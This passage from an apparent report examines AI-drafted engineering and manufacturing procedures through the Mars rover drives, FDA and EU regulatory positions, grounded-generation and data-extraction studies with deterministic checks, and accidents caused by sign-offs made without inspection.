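JPL has since combined AI drafts with its ordinary checks on a live mission. On December 8 and 10, 2025, the Perseverance rover drove 210 and 246 metres on Mars along routes that Anthropic's Claude models had planned. According to JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026), the AI analysed orbital images and slope data, then chose the waypoints, the fixed locations where the rover starts new instructions. Human planners normally do this. Engineers ran the commands through a virtual replica of the rover and verified over 500,000 variables before sending them.

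Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* is a vendor's account of its own product, but it has more detail on the review. JPL's engineers found that the plans needed only minor changes. For example, ground photographs that Claude had not seen gave a better view of the sand ripples on either side of a narrow corridor, and the drivers divided the route there more finely than Claude had.

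This is encouraging for the JPL team's argument, since the draft was good, reviewers improved it, and the rover arrived. AI drafts should be compared with human planning, which also fails sometimes. People had planned every earlier drive, including the one in 2009 on which the Spirit rover got stuck in a sand trap and never got out. Still, two successful drives are too few to establish a low failure rate.

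The checks were also stronger than those a build instruction usually gets. A simulator predicts where the rover will end up if it follows the plan, without relying on anyone's reading of the plan. JPL has no obvious equivalent for a bonding step, where the effects of the wrong adhesive may not show until a thermal test. The drivers could also improve Claude's route at the corridor because they had photographs that Claude lacked. A reviewer of a build instruction who has only the drawing the model worked from has to rely on their own knowledge for anything the drawing leaves out.

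The engineers estimate that planning with Claude will take half as long. According to Anthropic, the rover's operators can use that time for more drives, data and analysis. The AiBAT team hoped that saved time might go to extra review, which Anthropic does not list.

### What the FDA required of Purolea

Drug makers in the United States that use AI to help write procedures must, by law, have people check that the documents are accurate and comply with manufacturing rules. The FDA said this in its April 2026 warning letter to Purolea, which had used AI to write procedures. After a three-day inspection in October 2025, the agency found that Purolea had broken an existing regulation by failing to review them.

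Purolea had stopped making drugs by the time of the letter. If it resumes and uses AI for this kind of work, an authorized member of its quality unit (the drug industry's counterpart of QA) must review and clear the AI's output.

The rule that Purolea broke, *§ 211.22 Responsibilities of quality control unit* (eCFR), requires the quality unit to approve or reject every procedure or specification that affects a drug's identity, strength, quality or purity. The rule does not mention AI. Section 211.100 (Code of Federal Regulations, 2019) requires the departments concerned to draft, review and approve production procedures, and the quality unit to review and approve them as well. Staff must record and justify any departure from a procedure. The drug rules do not apply to JPL, but they closely resemble its arrangement of review by the author's organisation and by QA, with redlines for changes.

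According to the law firm Morgan Lewis in *FDA's Warning Letter Suggests Growing Scrutiny of AI Overreliance* (2026), the FDA's earlier warning letters about AI concerned whether an AI system was itself a medical device, whereas this one dealt with AI in manufacturing and quality work. The firm advises its clients that they remain fully responsible for anything an AI system produces for them.

The only specific AI failure the letter describes is an omission. According to the owner, the agent never mentioned that the law requires process validation, which means gathering evidence that a manufacturing process reliably yields a good product. The FDA did not identify any invented temperature, wrong ingredient or other confabulated value in the company's documents.

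This omission would have been easy to miss. The FDA cited section 211.100 for the requirement, but that section does not contain the word "validation". It calls for written procedures "designed to assure" that drugs have the quality they are supposed to have, and the agency treats validation as part of that. Someone could compare an AI-written procedure with the section line by line and find nothing missing, but a person who had worked in drug manufacturing would probably ask where the validation was. Similarly, a reviewer on the sensor job who knows that adhesives need to cure could notice that a bonding step has no cure.

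The Purolea case is weak evidence that review works, because the company did no proper review. It is also a poor case for measuring what AI contributed. Inspectors found insects, filth and leaves in the building. The company released products without testing them for microbes, and its quality unit did not make sure anyone reviewed batch records before release. A company run like this would very likely have broken the rules even if people had written its procedures. The letter makes clear who is responsible for an AI-written procedure, but it contains no evidence on how many errors a competent quality unit would catch.

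### What a review of AI-written procedures might involve

Gourav Pandey, a quality lead at the drug company Takeda, and Svyatoslav Borshchenko, chief executive of the software company GxPilot, discuss how to meet the requirement in BioPharm International's *What FDA's AI Warning Letter Tells Us About GMP Accountability* (2026). (GMP stands for good manufacturing practice.) They think the letter applies old responsibilities to a new way of drafting. They also point out that reviewers may face a procedure with a generic step that doesn't match the site's equipment, or a production record that reads well but lacks a required verification step.

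Under their proposal, a company first decides which tasks staff may use AI for. Before anyone reviews a draft, staff assemble a package of approved sources, such as the product specification and the validation report. A subject-matter expert then checks the draft against that package and the process the site actually uses. The quality unit approves the result just as it would a document written without AI. Finally, the company keeps the sources, the evidence of review and the approval history, so that an inspector can see how the document was produced.

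The expert's comparison with the real process is the most useful part for JPL. A reviewer who checks a sensor step against the drawing will catch item 7 in place of item 5, but not a missing instruction to keep the label on, because the drawing note doesn't mention the label. An engineer who has bonded these sensors would know to keep it on.

Pandey and Borshchenko would also match the amount of checking to the risk, with a light check for an internal training outline and a much heavier one for a production record. JPL could similarly review a propellant procedure more closely than a routine soldering job. This would use limited expert time sensibly, provided that the people who sort the documents know which steps are dangerous, including ones that look minor, such as throwing away a labelled bag.

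They go further than the AiBAT team on one point. They think the factual basis of a manufacturing document must come from approved sources, never from AI. This is a partial concession to those who want to restrict what the model can write instead of relying on reviewers to find its mistakes.

### Europe's more cautious draft

European regulators started from a different position in *Annex 22*, draft guidance on AI in drug manufacturing. The European Commission and PIC/S, an international body of medicines inspectorates, consulted on the draft in 2025. Under it, companies should not use language models in critical applications, meaning those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. In other applications, qualified staff must be responsible for making sure the output is suitable.

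One reason is that a language model may give different outputs for the same input. The draft covers only models whose output for a given input never changes, so that a company can test a model before use and expect the same behaviour later. A production record directly affects product quality, so AI-written records like Purolea's would presumably fall under the ban. If so, the human approval that the FDA asks for would not be enough in Europe.

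The ban may not remain in the final text. Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI* reports that the consultation drew about 1,300 comments and that the text was still a draft in early November 2026. According to *Good manufacturing practice*, the European Medicines Agency's (EMA) page on a workshop it held in June and July 2026, the comments suggested support for potentially allowing language models. The EMA asked experts how reliably guardrails can prevent or detect hallucinations, what human oversight companies would still need alongside them, and whether some critical decisions are beyond any combination of the two. These questions suggest that the agency is not confident that a signature from the quality unit is enough.

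Sachin Bhandari, a compliance consultant, gives an example in Pharmaceutical Online of how approval by competent reviewers can fail. A drug company used an AI tool to rate the seriousness of deviations, which are departures from normal manufacturing procedure. Each rating looked reasonable, and the quality team approved them all. When Bhandari and the company later compared the ratings by site, they found the tool had rated every deviation at one packaging site as medium or low, including some that were high-risk. The tool had learned from a site that made sterile products, and it scored events lower when words such as "sterile" were missing.

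Reviewers at JPL would have an advantage over that quality team because they can check an item number against a drawing, while a risk rating is a matter of judgement. But if the drawing leaves something out, such as a cure step that the template also lacks, they could approve a hundred instructions one at a time without noticing the pattern. They could also read a batch of instructions of the same type side by side, which would add little work to the existing reviews.

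The European draft also treats the reviewer as part of the system that needs checking. A company may test a model less if a person makes the final decision, but it must then monitor that person's training and consistency, as it would for any other manual process, and keep records of the reviews. For a critical process, this could mean reviewing every output. Bhandari considers monitoring the reviewer harder than testing the model, since most teams have much more practice at testing software than at showing that a person reviews consistently.

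Another clause requires a model to perform at least as well as the process it replaces, so the company has to know how well that process performs. The AiBAT team gives no error rate for manual authoring. To apply the European standard, JPL would first have to count the errors in the instructions its engineers write by hand.

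## The case for limiting the model to facts in the engineering record

Instead of relying on reviewers to catch the model's errors, a team can give the model fewer chances to make them. On this view, software should take the facts for each step from the engineering record, the model should only put them into words, and deterministic checks should catch its mistakes before anyone reads the draft. Experts and QA would still review the instruction, but they could spend their time on questions that software can't settle.

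Two studies from autumn 2026 tested different parts of this idea. One generated assembly instructions from a structured product record. The other used models to read satellite test records and pass the values to an analysis program. Neither study covered the whole process of turning a drawing into a build instruction.

### Assembly steps from a product record

*Automated Assembly Instruction Generation from CAD Models Using Grounded Large Language Models* (D'Souza, Khan and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype that starts from a computer-aided design (CAD) model. Software converts the CAD model into a typed record, in which each field accepts only one kind of value, and the language model never receives the design file. Parts have fields such as name, quantity and material. Constraints link two parts and can include a torque, which is how hard to tighten a bolt.

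Software also computes the assembly order, using topological sorting. Each constraint becomes an arrow from the part that goes on earlier to the part that goes on later. The program picks a part with no incoming arrows, adds it to the sequence, deletes its outgoing arrows and repeats. If several parts have no incoming arrows at once, the program flags them as ambiguous, because the constraints allow more than one order. If the arrows form a loop, no order can satisfy them all, so the program logs an inconsistency and lists the parts only to help someone find the fault.

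The model, Llama 3.3 70B, then writes one sentence per step, using only the part of the record that concerns that step as input. The prompt instructs it to copy part names, quantities and torques exactly, add no other facts, and give no safety advice beyond the warnings already attached to the step.

Next, the software uses fixed rules to check part names for trigger words. It flags any bolt with no torque value in the record and adds a warning to disconnect the power for any part with an electrical name. A second model call checks for missing safety information, ambiguous wording, missing parts and inconsistent quantities. A reviewer can edit or reorder the steps and add flags. The software blocks export of the PDF until the reviewer has resolved every required flag.

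### Four bolts at 2.5 Nm

The test assembly has a base plate, a motor bracket, a DC motor, four bolts, a shaft coupler and a cover plate, and its constraints allow them to be assembled only in that order. For the fourth step, the slice contains the name "M4 Hex Bolt", the quantity (4), the material (stainless steel A2) and the torque (2.5 newton-metres). The model's sentence had the right quantity and torque, and the exported page also shows the torque in a separate callout. The torque is an arbitrary fact, like a birthday, so the model would have had to guess it without the slice.

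The step could still go wrong. Suppose the model writes 25 Nm. The rule for bolts checks only whether the record contains a torque, and it does. The second model call receives the sentence, the part names and the warnings, but not the stored torque, so it can't check the 25 against it. The reviewer may notice that the sentence and the callout disagree. If not, the technician will probably snap the bolts, which are only 4 mm thick.

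A deterministic check could close this gap by extracting the number and unit from the sentence and comparing them with the record. Better still, the model could write a placeholder and let the software fill in the number.

The prompt also requires the exact quantity and torque but not the material, so the model could omit "stainless steel A2" and still follow the rules. This matters only if the technician has more than one kind of M4 bolt in the tray.

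D'Souza and colleagues acknowledge that the writing rules are "prompt constraints, not a formal guarantee" and that a model can break them, so they keep a person in charge of release.

### One built-in assembly

The evidence comes from one run of 20 to 35 seconds on this six-part assembly. The prototype includes the assembly as a fallback for when its software for reading CAD files is unavailable, so the run did not test whether the system can extract facts from a real design. D'Souza and colleagues claim only that the workflow is feasible and report no error rate.

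The run produced one false alarm. The rule for electrical parts matches words such as "motor" in a part's name, so the motor bracket got the same warning to disconnect the power as the motor. One unnecessary warning is harmless, but a reviewer who sees dozens may start dismissing them unread. A missing warning is more dangerous, and a part gets no warning if its name contains no trigger word, whatever voltage it carries.

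The assembly order also depends on the recorded constraints being complete and correct. If nobody recorded that the cover plate goes on after the coupler, the program would probably flag the order as ambiguous, but if someone recorded the reverse, it would put the cover on first without a flag. The prototype does not check the geometry to confirm that a part can reach its place or that a tool will fit around it, and the team leaves this for later work.

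Engineers in other safety-critical fields have proposed a similar division of labour. *Validating ETCS Data with the B Mathematical Language* (2026) describes a plan for railway signalling data in which a model proposes an edit, a solver checks it against the affected rules, and an engineer confirms it. A log records each proposal with the solver's result. *Satellite Intelligence* (2026), a survey of AI for satellites, recommends that deterministic tools check a model's plan before flight software or ground operators authorise it. Who must authorise what depends on safety classes that people set in advance, not on the model's judgement. JPL could apply the same principle to inspection points, so that a drafting model never decides which steps need one.

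Sadeqi Bajestani, Mun and Kim, in *Human-in-the-loop and large language models in smart manufacturing*, also combine structured verification with human oversight, but they present their scheme as a synthesis of the literature, not a tested design.

### Reading satellite test records

At JPL, many of the facts for a build instruction are in drawing notes, and in the AiBAT test the model made most of its errors when parsing those notes. A grounded system therefore also needs to extract facts from documents reliably. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *Language Models Meet Vibration Testing for LEO Constellation Satellites*, using records from vibration tests of a satellite's folded solar array.

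In these tests, engineers shake the array at a range of frequencies. They reduce the input at frequencies where some point on the array would shake too hard, which is called notching. Too little notching can damage the array, and too much makes the test too mild. The models in this study read the Chinese test records and filled in 76 fields, such as the frequency range, the list of test runs and the response limit of 65 g (65 times the acceleration of gravity). A fixed program then used some of these fields to calculate the notches. The models did not write instructions or decide where to notch.

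The team used two models, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Alibaba's Qwen-plus. Each read five versions of the records, including one with a different layout and one with different units and wording. For each version, the model filled in the fields once without citing evidence and once with a supporting quote for every value, which gave 20 completed sets of fields.

The team scored the sets without quotes against a reference of 224 facts, using a measure called F1. Precision, P, is the share of the model's facts that are right, and recall, R, is the share of the reference facts that the model found. F1 combines them as

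F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

and reaches 1 only if the model finds every fact and adds no false ones. The lowest score was 0.98, when Qwen-plus had a precision of 0.991 and a recall of 0.969 on records split into four parts. The highest was 1.0. A conventional program that searched for fixed text patterns also scored 1.0 on the text its authors wrote it for, but only 0.126 after the layout changed. This is a good reason to use a language model for this job at all, since engineers word and arrange the same facts in different ways.

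A high F1 does not guarantee a correct result, because a single wrong fact could be the response limit. Wu and colleagues therefore also counted silent errors, in which the program finishes with a wrong value in a field it uses. Without any checks, 16 of the 20 sets gave exactly the right notches, three differed only by rounding, and one caused a silent error.

### Six checks before the analysis

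The team put six deterministic checks between the models and the analysis program. The last column of the table gives an invented equivalent for the step that bonds temperature sensors to a circuit board.

| Check | In the vibration study | Possible equivalent for the sensor step |
|---|---|---|
| Units | Each quantity has an explicit unit, and software does the conversions | A cure temperature has "°C" after it |
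| Physics | Values are plausible together, such as a response limit 1 to 20 times the highest input | The cure temperature is below the sensor's maximum |
| Quotes | The supporting quote is in the record word for word and fits the value | "Item 5" is in the drawing note |
| Second model | Another model got the same value from the same text | Two models both extract item 5 |
| Measurement files | The value matches data from the test equipment | Item 5 is an adhesive in the parts list |
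| Applicability | Test levels match those for which the team trained its prediction model | The template is approved for this type of sensor |

Any one of the checks for units, physics, measurement files and applicability can reject a value. Under the team's default policy, the two models must also agree on a value that passes these checks. If they disagree, the software can use the measurement files to resolve the disagreement. If a field that the program uses fails, the analysis stops.

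Real errors in these fields were rare, so the team also injected 16 errors. The checks stopped all 16 and the one real error. Without the checks, 16 of the 17 would have run, and the other, a limit with no unit, would have made the program fail. The team then added a rounding rule and had the software query a model again about fields whose quotes had failed. After these repairs, all 20 sets gave exactly the right notches.

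No single check caught every injected error. For example, the team changed the limit from 65 g to 56 g. The physics check passed the new value because 56 g is physically plausible, but it did not match the quote, the second model's answer or the measurement files. The lower limit would have increased unnecessary notching by 16%.

### How 65 g became 637.7 g

The one real silent error involved units. One version of the records gave accelerations in m/s², so the 65 g limit appeared as 637.7 m/s² (1 g is about 9.81 m/s²). Qwen-plus copied the number correctly but labelled it "g". It made the same mistake with the other accelerations, so input levels of 2 g and 8 g became 19.6 g and 78.5 g.

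The units check passed these values because each had a unit. The physics rule on the response limit couldn't detect the error either, because the wrong limit was about eight times the wrong top input (637.7 / 78.5), which is about the same ratio as for the correct values (65 / 8). But another physics rule requires the input level to be continuous from one frequency band to the next. Below 8 Hz, the test specifies a movement of 7.75 mm either side of the centre, which is 2 g at 8 Hz. The next band started at 19.6 g, and this jump is presumably what the physics check detected. The quotes, the second model, the measurement files and the applicability check also exposed the error.

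Wu and colleagues estimate that without the checks, the program would have produced 24% more unnecessary notching. This would have made the array's test too gentle but would not have endangered the array.

The error would have been more dangerous if only the limit had been wrong. Suppose a point on the array would shake at 100 g. With the correct limit of 65 g, the program reduces the input. With a limit of 637.7 g, it leaves the input at full strength, and the array shakes harder than the correct limit allows. When the team injected this version of the error, the program failed to notch some frequencies where the response exceeded the correct limit. The physics rule works in this case because 637.7 is about 80 times the correct top input of 8 g.

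When the software asked Qwen-plus again, showing it only the relevant part of the records, the model returned the right values.

### Finding what the model left out

A quote can show that a value is in the record, but not that the model found everything it should have. In one injected error, the team removed the Z axis from the list of directions in which the tests shook the array. In another, the model's output included only one of the two aborted runs in the record. The remaining values still had accurate quotes, so the quote check passed them.

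The team tried a lenient policy that accepted a value if either the quote check or the second model supported it. With the measurement files switched off, this policy let both omissions through. The default policy stopped them because the second model had found the missing items.

Wu and colleagues' results don't quite support their conclusion that agreement between models is essential. With the measurement files switched back on, even the lenient policy stopped both omissions, because the files included data for the missing axis and runs. The second model was essential only when there was no independent list to compare with. For a build instruction, the parts list can fill that role. If PRT2 is on the list and no step installs it, software can flag the omission. An instruction such as "leave the label on" may not be on any list, so software might not catch its omission this way.

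Telling a model to be complete may not help. In *Precision Is Not Faithfulness*, Santillana (2026) had models explain decisions in Formula 1 races using only the timing data in the prompt. The data supported about 80% to 90% of their claims, but the explanations covered only 42% to 84% of the relevant facts. Asking five of the models to state every fact they could support reduced their average coverage from 60% to 47%. Having software list the wrong claims and missing facts and ask for a revision worked better. For one model, this raised the share of correct claims from 64% to 88%. The method requires a complete list of the facts that belong in the text.

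Requiring quotes also failed to catch a correct value in the wrong place. In all five versions without quotes, Qwen-plus entered the 65 g response limit as the threshold for aborting the test, although the records give no abort threshold. The basic quote check accepted this value when it appeared again with a quote, because the quoted sentence contains "65 g". The team removed it by writing a special rule that the quote must mention aborting. A draft with item 5 in the connector step could pass the basic check in the same way.

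In a small writing test after the vibration study's analysis, each model wrote a short summary containing 36 numbers. The team then swapped numbers within the summaries, 30 times for each model. A check that each number appeared somewhere in the results missed every swap, but a check that matched each number to the right wing, axis and quantity caught them all. The second check worked only when the summaries followed a set pattern. In earlier summaries with freer wording, the software could match only 23 of 33 numbers for one model and 11 of 27 for the other. Software can check repetitive one-sentence steps like those in the assembly prototype, though they may be dull to read.

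### When two models agree on a mistake

A second model adds little if it makes the same mistakes as the first. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often share errors, especially if they are accurate or come from the same developer. Song (2026) reports in *When Does a Second Model Help?* that, on one set of tests, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Chance alone would give 33% on a four-option multiple-choice question. Two models could therefore misread an ambiguous drawing note in the same way and pass the agreement check.

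How the second model is used also matters. When Wu and colleagues asked each model to criticise the other's output, DeepSeek found five of Qwen-plus's seven known errors and raised no false alarms, but Qwen-plus found neither of DeepSeek's two errors and objected to 13 correct fields. Having both models read the record independently and comparing the results in software avoids relying on either model's judgement.

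Song tested reviews of finished work, using 150 errors planted in code, tutorials and presentation scripts. One review by the model that wrote the material plus one by a different model found 56.7% of the errors and missed 43.3%, while two reviews by the original model found 42.7%. The mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by the strongest outside model, so some of the gain may have come from using a better reviewer and not just a different one.

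A related method measures how much probability a second model gives to the first model's answer. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) found this useful for spotting wrong answers, but the method did worse than chance in one comparison between models of nearly equal accuracy.

### The cost of stopping correct drafts

Wu and colleagues also tried a strict policy, which rejected a value unless both the quote check and the second model supported it. It stopped every error but also four of 23 correct sets, while the default policy stopped none of the correct ones. (There are more than 20 correct sets because the comparison included some outputs from before the repairs.) The false stops came from the quote check, which rejected correct values when the model had quoted the wrong words or too few. Across the quoted outputs, the check removed 61 values, 53 of them correct.

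At the same rate of false stops, JPL would wrongly stop about 1,200 of its 7,000 build instructions a year, or roughly five every working day. After the repairs, the strict policy stopped only one correct set in 20, which would mean 350 false stops a year at JPL. Build instructions may turn out quite differently, but false stops clearly matter at this scale. They take up engineers' time, and engineers who have cleared many may start to clear them without looking. A sensible compromise might be to keep the strict policy for the most dangerous work.

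### One test campaign

The checks stopped all 17 errors, which is a strong result, but the test was narrow. The records came from one test campaign on one product, only one of the errors was real, and the team designed the other 16. Even if the 17 were a random sample of all the errors models make, the checks could miss up to about 16% of errors, at 95% confidence.

The team also developed and tested the checks on the same records. It designed the repairs on two versions of the records and froze the repairs before trying them on the other three, which is good practice. But it added the rule for rounding converted units after looking at a version it had meant to hold back. The measurement files aren't fully independent either, because the analysis program reads the same files. Wu and colleagues say they need records from other organisations to confirm the results.

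Such a test would be cheap, since all the model calls in the study cost about 15 US cents and JPL already has thousands of signed build instructions and the drawings they are based on. The main cost would be the experts' time to establish the right answers.

### When the record is wrong or incomplete

Grounding a model in the engineering record can't correct errors in that record. The Genesis drawing showed the switches upside down. A model's quotes from it would have been accurate, and a second model would probably have agreed with the first.

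A typed record would at least make such a mistake easier to trace. D'Souza and colleagues designed theirs so that a reviewer can follow a sentence back to the field it came from. If an engineer later found that item 5 was the wrong adhesive, software could use those links to list every step that depended on it. Drafting systems don't always offer this. In a related field, Orimoloye and Reza (2026) found in *AI-Driven Test Case Generation from Natural Language Requirements* that none of 26 approaches to generating software tests met all six of their criteria, which included traceability and control of hallucination.

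Missing know-how, such as the handling details the sensor note leaves out, is probably more common than a wrong drawing. Wu and colleagues found similar gaps when they reviewed 20 conditions they had set by hand in their earlier analysis code. The models could read only 14 of these from the test records. Three more were in the measurement files, and the last three were choices about the analysis method or details of the code.

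A strict grounding rule can make omissions worse. The assembly prototype forbids any safety advice that isn't in the record. A general-purpose model may have learned from its training data that adhesives need time to cure, but under this rule it could not mention curing unless someone had already recorded it. The rule prevents invented warnings but also blocks useful ones. To avoid this, the model could list possible omissions in a separate note to the reviewer. A false suggestion there would waste a minute but could not reach the technician as an instruction.

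### What the rover planners could simulate

The AI-planned drives on Mars in December 2025 show how engineers can deal with some of these limits. According to Anthropic, JPL's engineers first gave the model data and experience they had gathered from years of driving the rover. JPL could do the same for build instructions by having its experts write down what the drawings leave out, though this would take a lot of their time and they would not remember everything.

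Claude also wrote its route as commands in Rover Markup Language, a programming language for Mars rovers, so JPL could test them on its virtual replica. For a build instruction, software could calculate whether a bolt can withstand a torque or whether two rigid parts will collide. It would be much harder to predict whether a technician will trap an air bubble in the adhesive or press too hard on the sensor.

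The rover has a further safeguard while driving. According to NASA JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Sets Off-World Record for Total Distance Driven* (2026), it photographs the ground as it moves, maps the hazards and chooses its own path between waypoints. It has covered more than 90% of its total distance this way. The article says that planners on Earth choose the waypoints, which suggests that AI planning had not become routine by October 2026, although a general news article may not have mentioned it.

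In a build, the technician is the closest equivalent to the rover's hazard avoidance. A technician may well stop if a bolt feels wrong at 20 Nm, but might not notice an adhesive that conducts heat poorly, because it can look and handle like the right one.

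## The case that sign-offs are too weak a safeguard

Even if software limits the model to facts in the engineering record, people still have to sign off the instruction and the finished work. A signature shows that someone took responsibility for a check, but not that they did the check. Two well-documented accidents, neither involving AI, happened after people signed off work without looking at the hardware. Sceptics see such cases as a reason not to rely on sign-offs to catch a model's errors until someone has measured how many they catch.

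### Three signatures for 24 missing bolts

On September 6, 2003, a crew at Lockheed Martin's factory in Sunnyvale, California, was using a turnover cart to tilt the weather satellite NOAA N-Prime from vertical to horizontal so that technicians could adjust an instrument. At 13 degrees of tilt, the satellite slipped off the cart and fell about three feet to the floor. According to NASA's *NOAA N-PRIME Mishap Investigation* (2004), the agency had spent an estimated $223 million on the satellite. Its batteries were fully charged and its propulsion system was under pressure, but the fall injured nobody.

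The satellite was on an adapter plate that 24 bolts should have held to the cart. In late August, technicians from a military satellite programme that shared the cart had begun to replace the plate with their own. They took out the bolts, then discovered that the cart had a red tag because of a faulty jack. They decided to use their own cart and left the plate on the shared one, without bolts or a warning note. Company rules did not require them to tell anyone, because each team had to verify the cart for itself before using it.

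The procedure for the N-Prime satellite included a step to "assure" the cart's configuration, which three people had to sign. The lead technician signed that the crew had followed every step, the test engineer in charge signed that the crew had performed the steps and that someone had witnessed any tightening of bolts, and a quality inspector signed that the crew had completed the steps successfully.

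None of the three had checked that the bolts were there. The test engineer relied on paperwork from an earlier operation. The lead technician trusted the engineer and signed without doing or witnessing the check. The inspector was on the way to a job in another building when the crew phoned at about 6:30 a.m., and the crew had finished preparing the cart by the time the inspector arrived at 6:42. The inspector stamped the step without examining it, and the lift began about three minutes later. The rules allowed an inspector to verify a step after the crew had done it, so the inspector could still have checked the bolts before stamping.

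The crew had other chances to notice the missing bolts. A supervisor filling in as a technician remarked on some empty bolt holes, but nobody went to look. The engineer seems to have thought the supervisor meant a different joint, where the crew had deliberately installed only 44 of the 88 bolts, as was normal practice. Technicians also wiped the plate with alcohol, directly over holes where bolt heads normally stick up. Crew members remembered the operation as the smoothest they had ever done, and the board believed this was because the bolt heads weren't in the way.

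Every move of the satellite was also a mandatory government inspection point, so a government representative had to be present. The representative, reached at home by phone, told the crew to go ahead and arrived almost an hour after the satellite fell. The board thought the accident might have happened even with the representative there. The representative had watched satellites being turned over on 20 to 25 occasions but had never seen anyone prepare the cart, so might have watched the lift without thinking about the plate.

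Three signatures give three chances to catch a mistake only if the signers check independently. At Sunnyvale, two signers relied on the third, who relied on old paperwork, so the extra signatures added no protection. The same could happen with an AI draft if QA assumes the author's colleagues checked the item numbers, the colleagues assume the author did, and the author assumes the software did.

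### Why people signed without looking

The board found that signing without looking was routine at the factory. The Defense Contract Management Agency, which oversees contractors for the US government, had written many requests for corrective action, several of them about improper stamping. It did not check whether the company had fixed the problems, and in its own audits it reported that the facility was healthy.

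The board also judged that QA was understaffed, with three inspectors covering both satellite programmes. The government's representative was the factory's retired product assurance manager, who knew the staff well and, in the board's view, may have trusted former colleagues too much.

Planning was hurried. Managers had brought the operation forward from the following Wednesday, and some of the crew learned only at the end of Friday that they would be working the next day. The lead technician who normally prepared the cart for this engineer stayed away after a dispute over requests to work on the satellite without approved paperwork. The procedure also called for a safety engineer, but nobody told one about the operation. Someone correctly noted this in the margin of the procedure, but the work continued.

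The closest parallel to reviewing an AI draft is the approval of the redlines, four new steps that someone had written by hand into the instrument's procedure before the operation. They broke the company's rules on redlines, but the test engineer and a quality engineer approved them. The changes made the crew jump between sections of a procedure that nobody had used in that form before. The procedure had gone through the proper approval channels without a hazard analysis. The board thought the redlines contributed to the engineer's mistake, though they did not cause the bolts' removal. They show that two authorised reviewers can approve a document that breaks a plain rule about how to write it.

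The board is not entirely consistent about the word "assure". In its summary, it says the procedures required a physical and visual check, but one of its detailed findings is that they did not explain how to "assure" the cart or specify a visual inspection. The step probably referred to another section that contained the actual checks, without giving its number. The board also found that the engineer's shortcut went against the standard procedure and the engineer's training. The procedure therefore required the right check, and the accident was mainly a failure of execution and oversight, which the vague wording made easier.

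A correct instruction did not protect the satellite, so a better draft can't be relied on to make up for weak checking. The wording still matters, because a model may copy words such as "assure" from old instructions. The board recommended that the company define "assure", "verify" and similar terms. A deterministic check could also flag any step that uses one of these terms without naming what to look at or measure.

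### The Boeing door plug: no record and no inspection

On January 5, 2024, a panel came off the side of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737-9 as it climbed through about 14,800 feet after leaving Portland, Oregon. Seven passengers and a flight attendant had minor injuries. The panel was a door plug, which fills an opening where some versions of the airplane have an exit. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that four bolts that should have stopped the plug from sliding upwards were missing before Boeing delivered the airplane. The NTSB's *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282* (2025) traces their absence to the factory in Renton, Washington.

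In September 2023, workers there had to remove the bolts and open the plug so that a supplier, Spirit AeroSystems, could replace five faulty rivets. Boeing's rules required a removal record, which lists the steps for restoring the part and the signatures each step needs, including QA's. Nobody created one. Someone closed the plug on September 19 without the bolts, and QA did not inspect it because there was no record requiring an inspection. The investigators could not establish who had opened or closed the plug.

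Two days earlier, someone had written in the factory's message log that any removal needed a record first. On the evening of September 19, workers discussing how to refit the interior also texted each other a photo of the closed plug. It shows three of the four bolt locations, all empty, so the error was photographed before the flight, as it was with the Vega rocket's cables.

The next day, when wall panels already covered the plug, a quality inspector gave the final sign-off for the job that included the rivet repair. The inspector later told investigators that this meant checking that all the rivet steps had signatures, not looking at the airplane.

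Inspection worked better for the rivets themselves. On September 6, a mechanic and a quality inspector, both contractors for Spirit, recorded that the rivets had been replaced. The same day, Boeing's own quality staff found that someone had only painted over them. According to Spirit, the mechanic had confused the airplane with another one. Boeing's staff caught the error because the paperwork for the damaged rivets required an inspection, whereas no paperwork required an inspection of the plug.

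The NTSB blamed the accident mainly on Boeing's training, guidance and oversight. The instruction for removing parts was more than 50 pages long and contained more exceptions than directions on when to create a record. Boeing had revised it substantially 11 times between 2013 and 2023 without solving the problem. The only member of the door team with experience opening plugs was on leave on September 18 and 19, and none of the members on duty when the plug was opened had ever opened one.

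### An omission can remove its own inspection

An AI draft could omit an inspection in a similar way. If a draft for the sensor job leaves out the cure, it will probably also leave out the line where an inspector would sign for it. At the end of the job, the inspector will find every required signature in the build book and close it, because the inspector is checking the signatures against the same document that lacks the step.

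The comparison with Boeing is inexact because Boeing's workers failed to create a required record, whereas an AI draft would go through two reviews before anyone used it. An inspector who knows NASA's adhesives standard might also ask about the cure without being prompted. But reviewers and inspectors would both need to remember something missing from the document, which is harder than checking something written in it.

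The sensible remedy is to compile the list of inspections independently of the draft. QA could work out the inspection points from the drawing and the relevant standards before reading the draft, then compare the two. Software could do part of this for common operations. A rule might block any instruction with a bonding step that lacks a cure or a signature for the cure. The weakness of such rules is that they would not cover unusual jobs, such as opening the door plug.

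Making a missing step physically obvious is better still. After the accident, Boeing and Spirit designed devices that would prevent workers from installing the wall panels over an unsecured plug, and lanyards that would keep removed bolts hanging in view. The companies were still working towards certification in May 2025. A build instruction can do something similar by having the storeroom issue exactly four bolts for a four-bolt joint, so that a forgotten one stays in the tray, but no check this simple will show whether adhesive has cured.

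### Asking for proof before reliance

The FDA's letter to Purolea requires human approval of AI-written procedures, but that requirement doesn't show that approval works. Some safety engineers want evidence that it does before anyone relies on a person to supervise a model.

*Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments*, a NASA report by Graydon and Lehman (2025), covers assurance arguments, not build instructions. An assurance argument is a structured case, backed by evidence, that a system such as an aircraft is safe enough. Graydon and Lehman found 14 works that proposed using language models to write such arguments, look for flaws in them or translate them into formal logic.

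Eight of the 14 described a test of whether this worked. Some quizzed the model on the notation for safety arguments, although the answers are in manuals available online. Others asked it to reproduce something that people had already written. In one such test, a model looked for objections to 58 propositions in an argument about the Large Hadron Collider, and fully matched more than half of the objections that people had identified. But the examples in these tests were older than the models' training data, so a model might have been repeating what it had seen. They were also small and academic, far simpler than a real aircraft certification. Graydon and Lehman concluded that nobody had shown that the models were effective.

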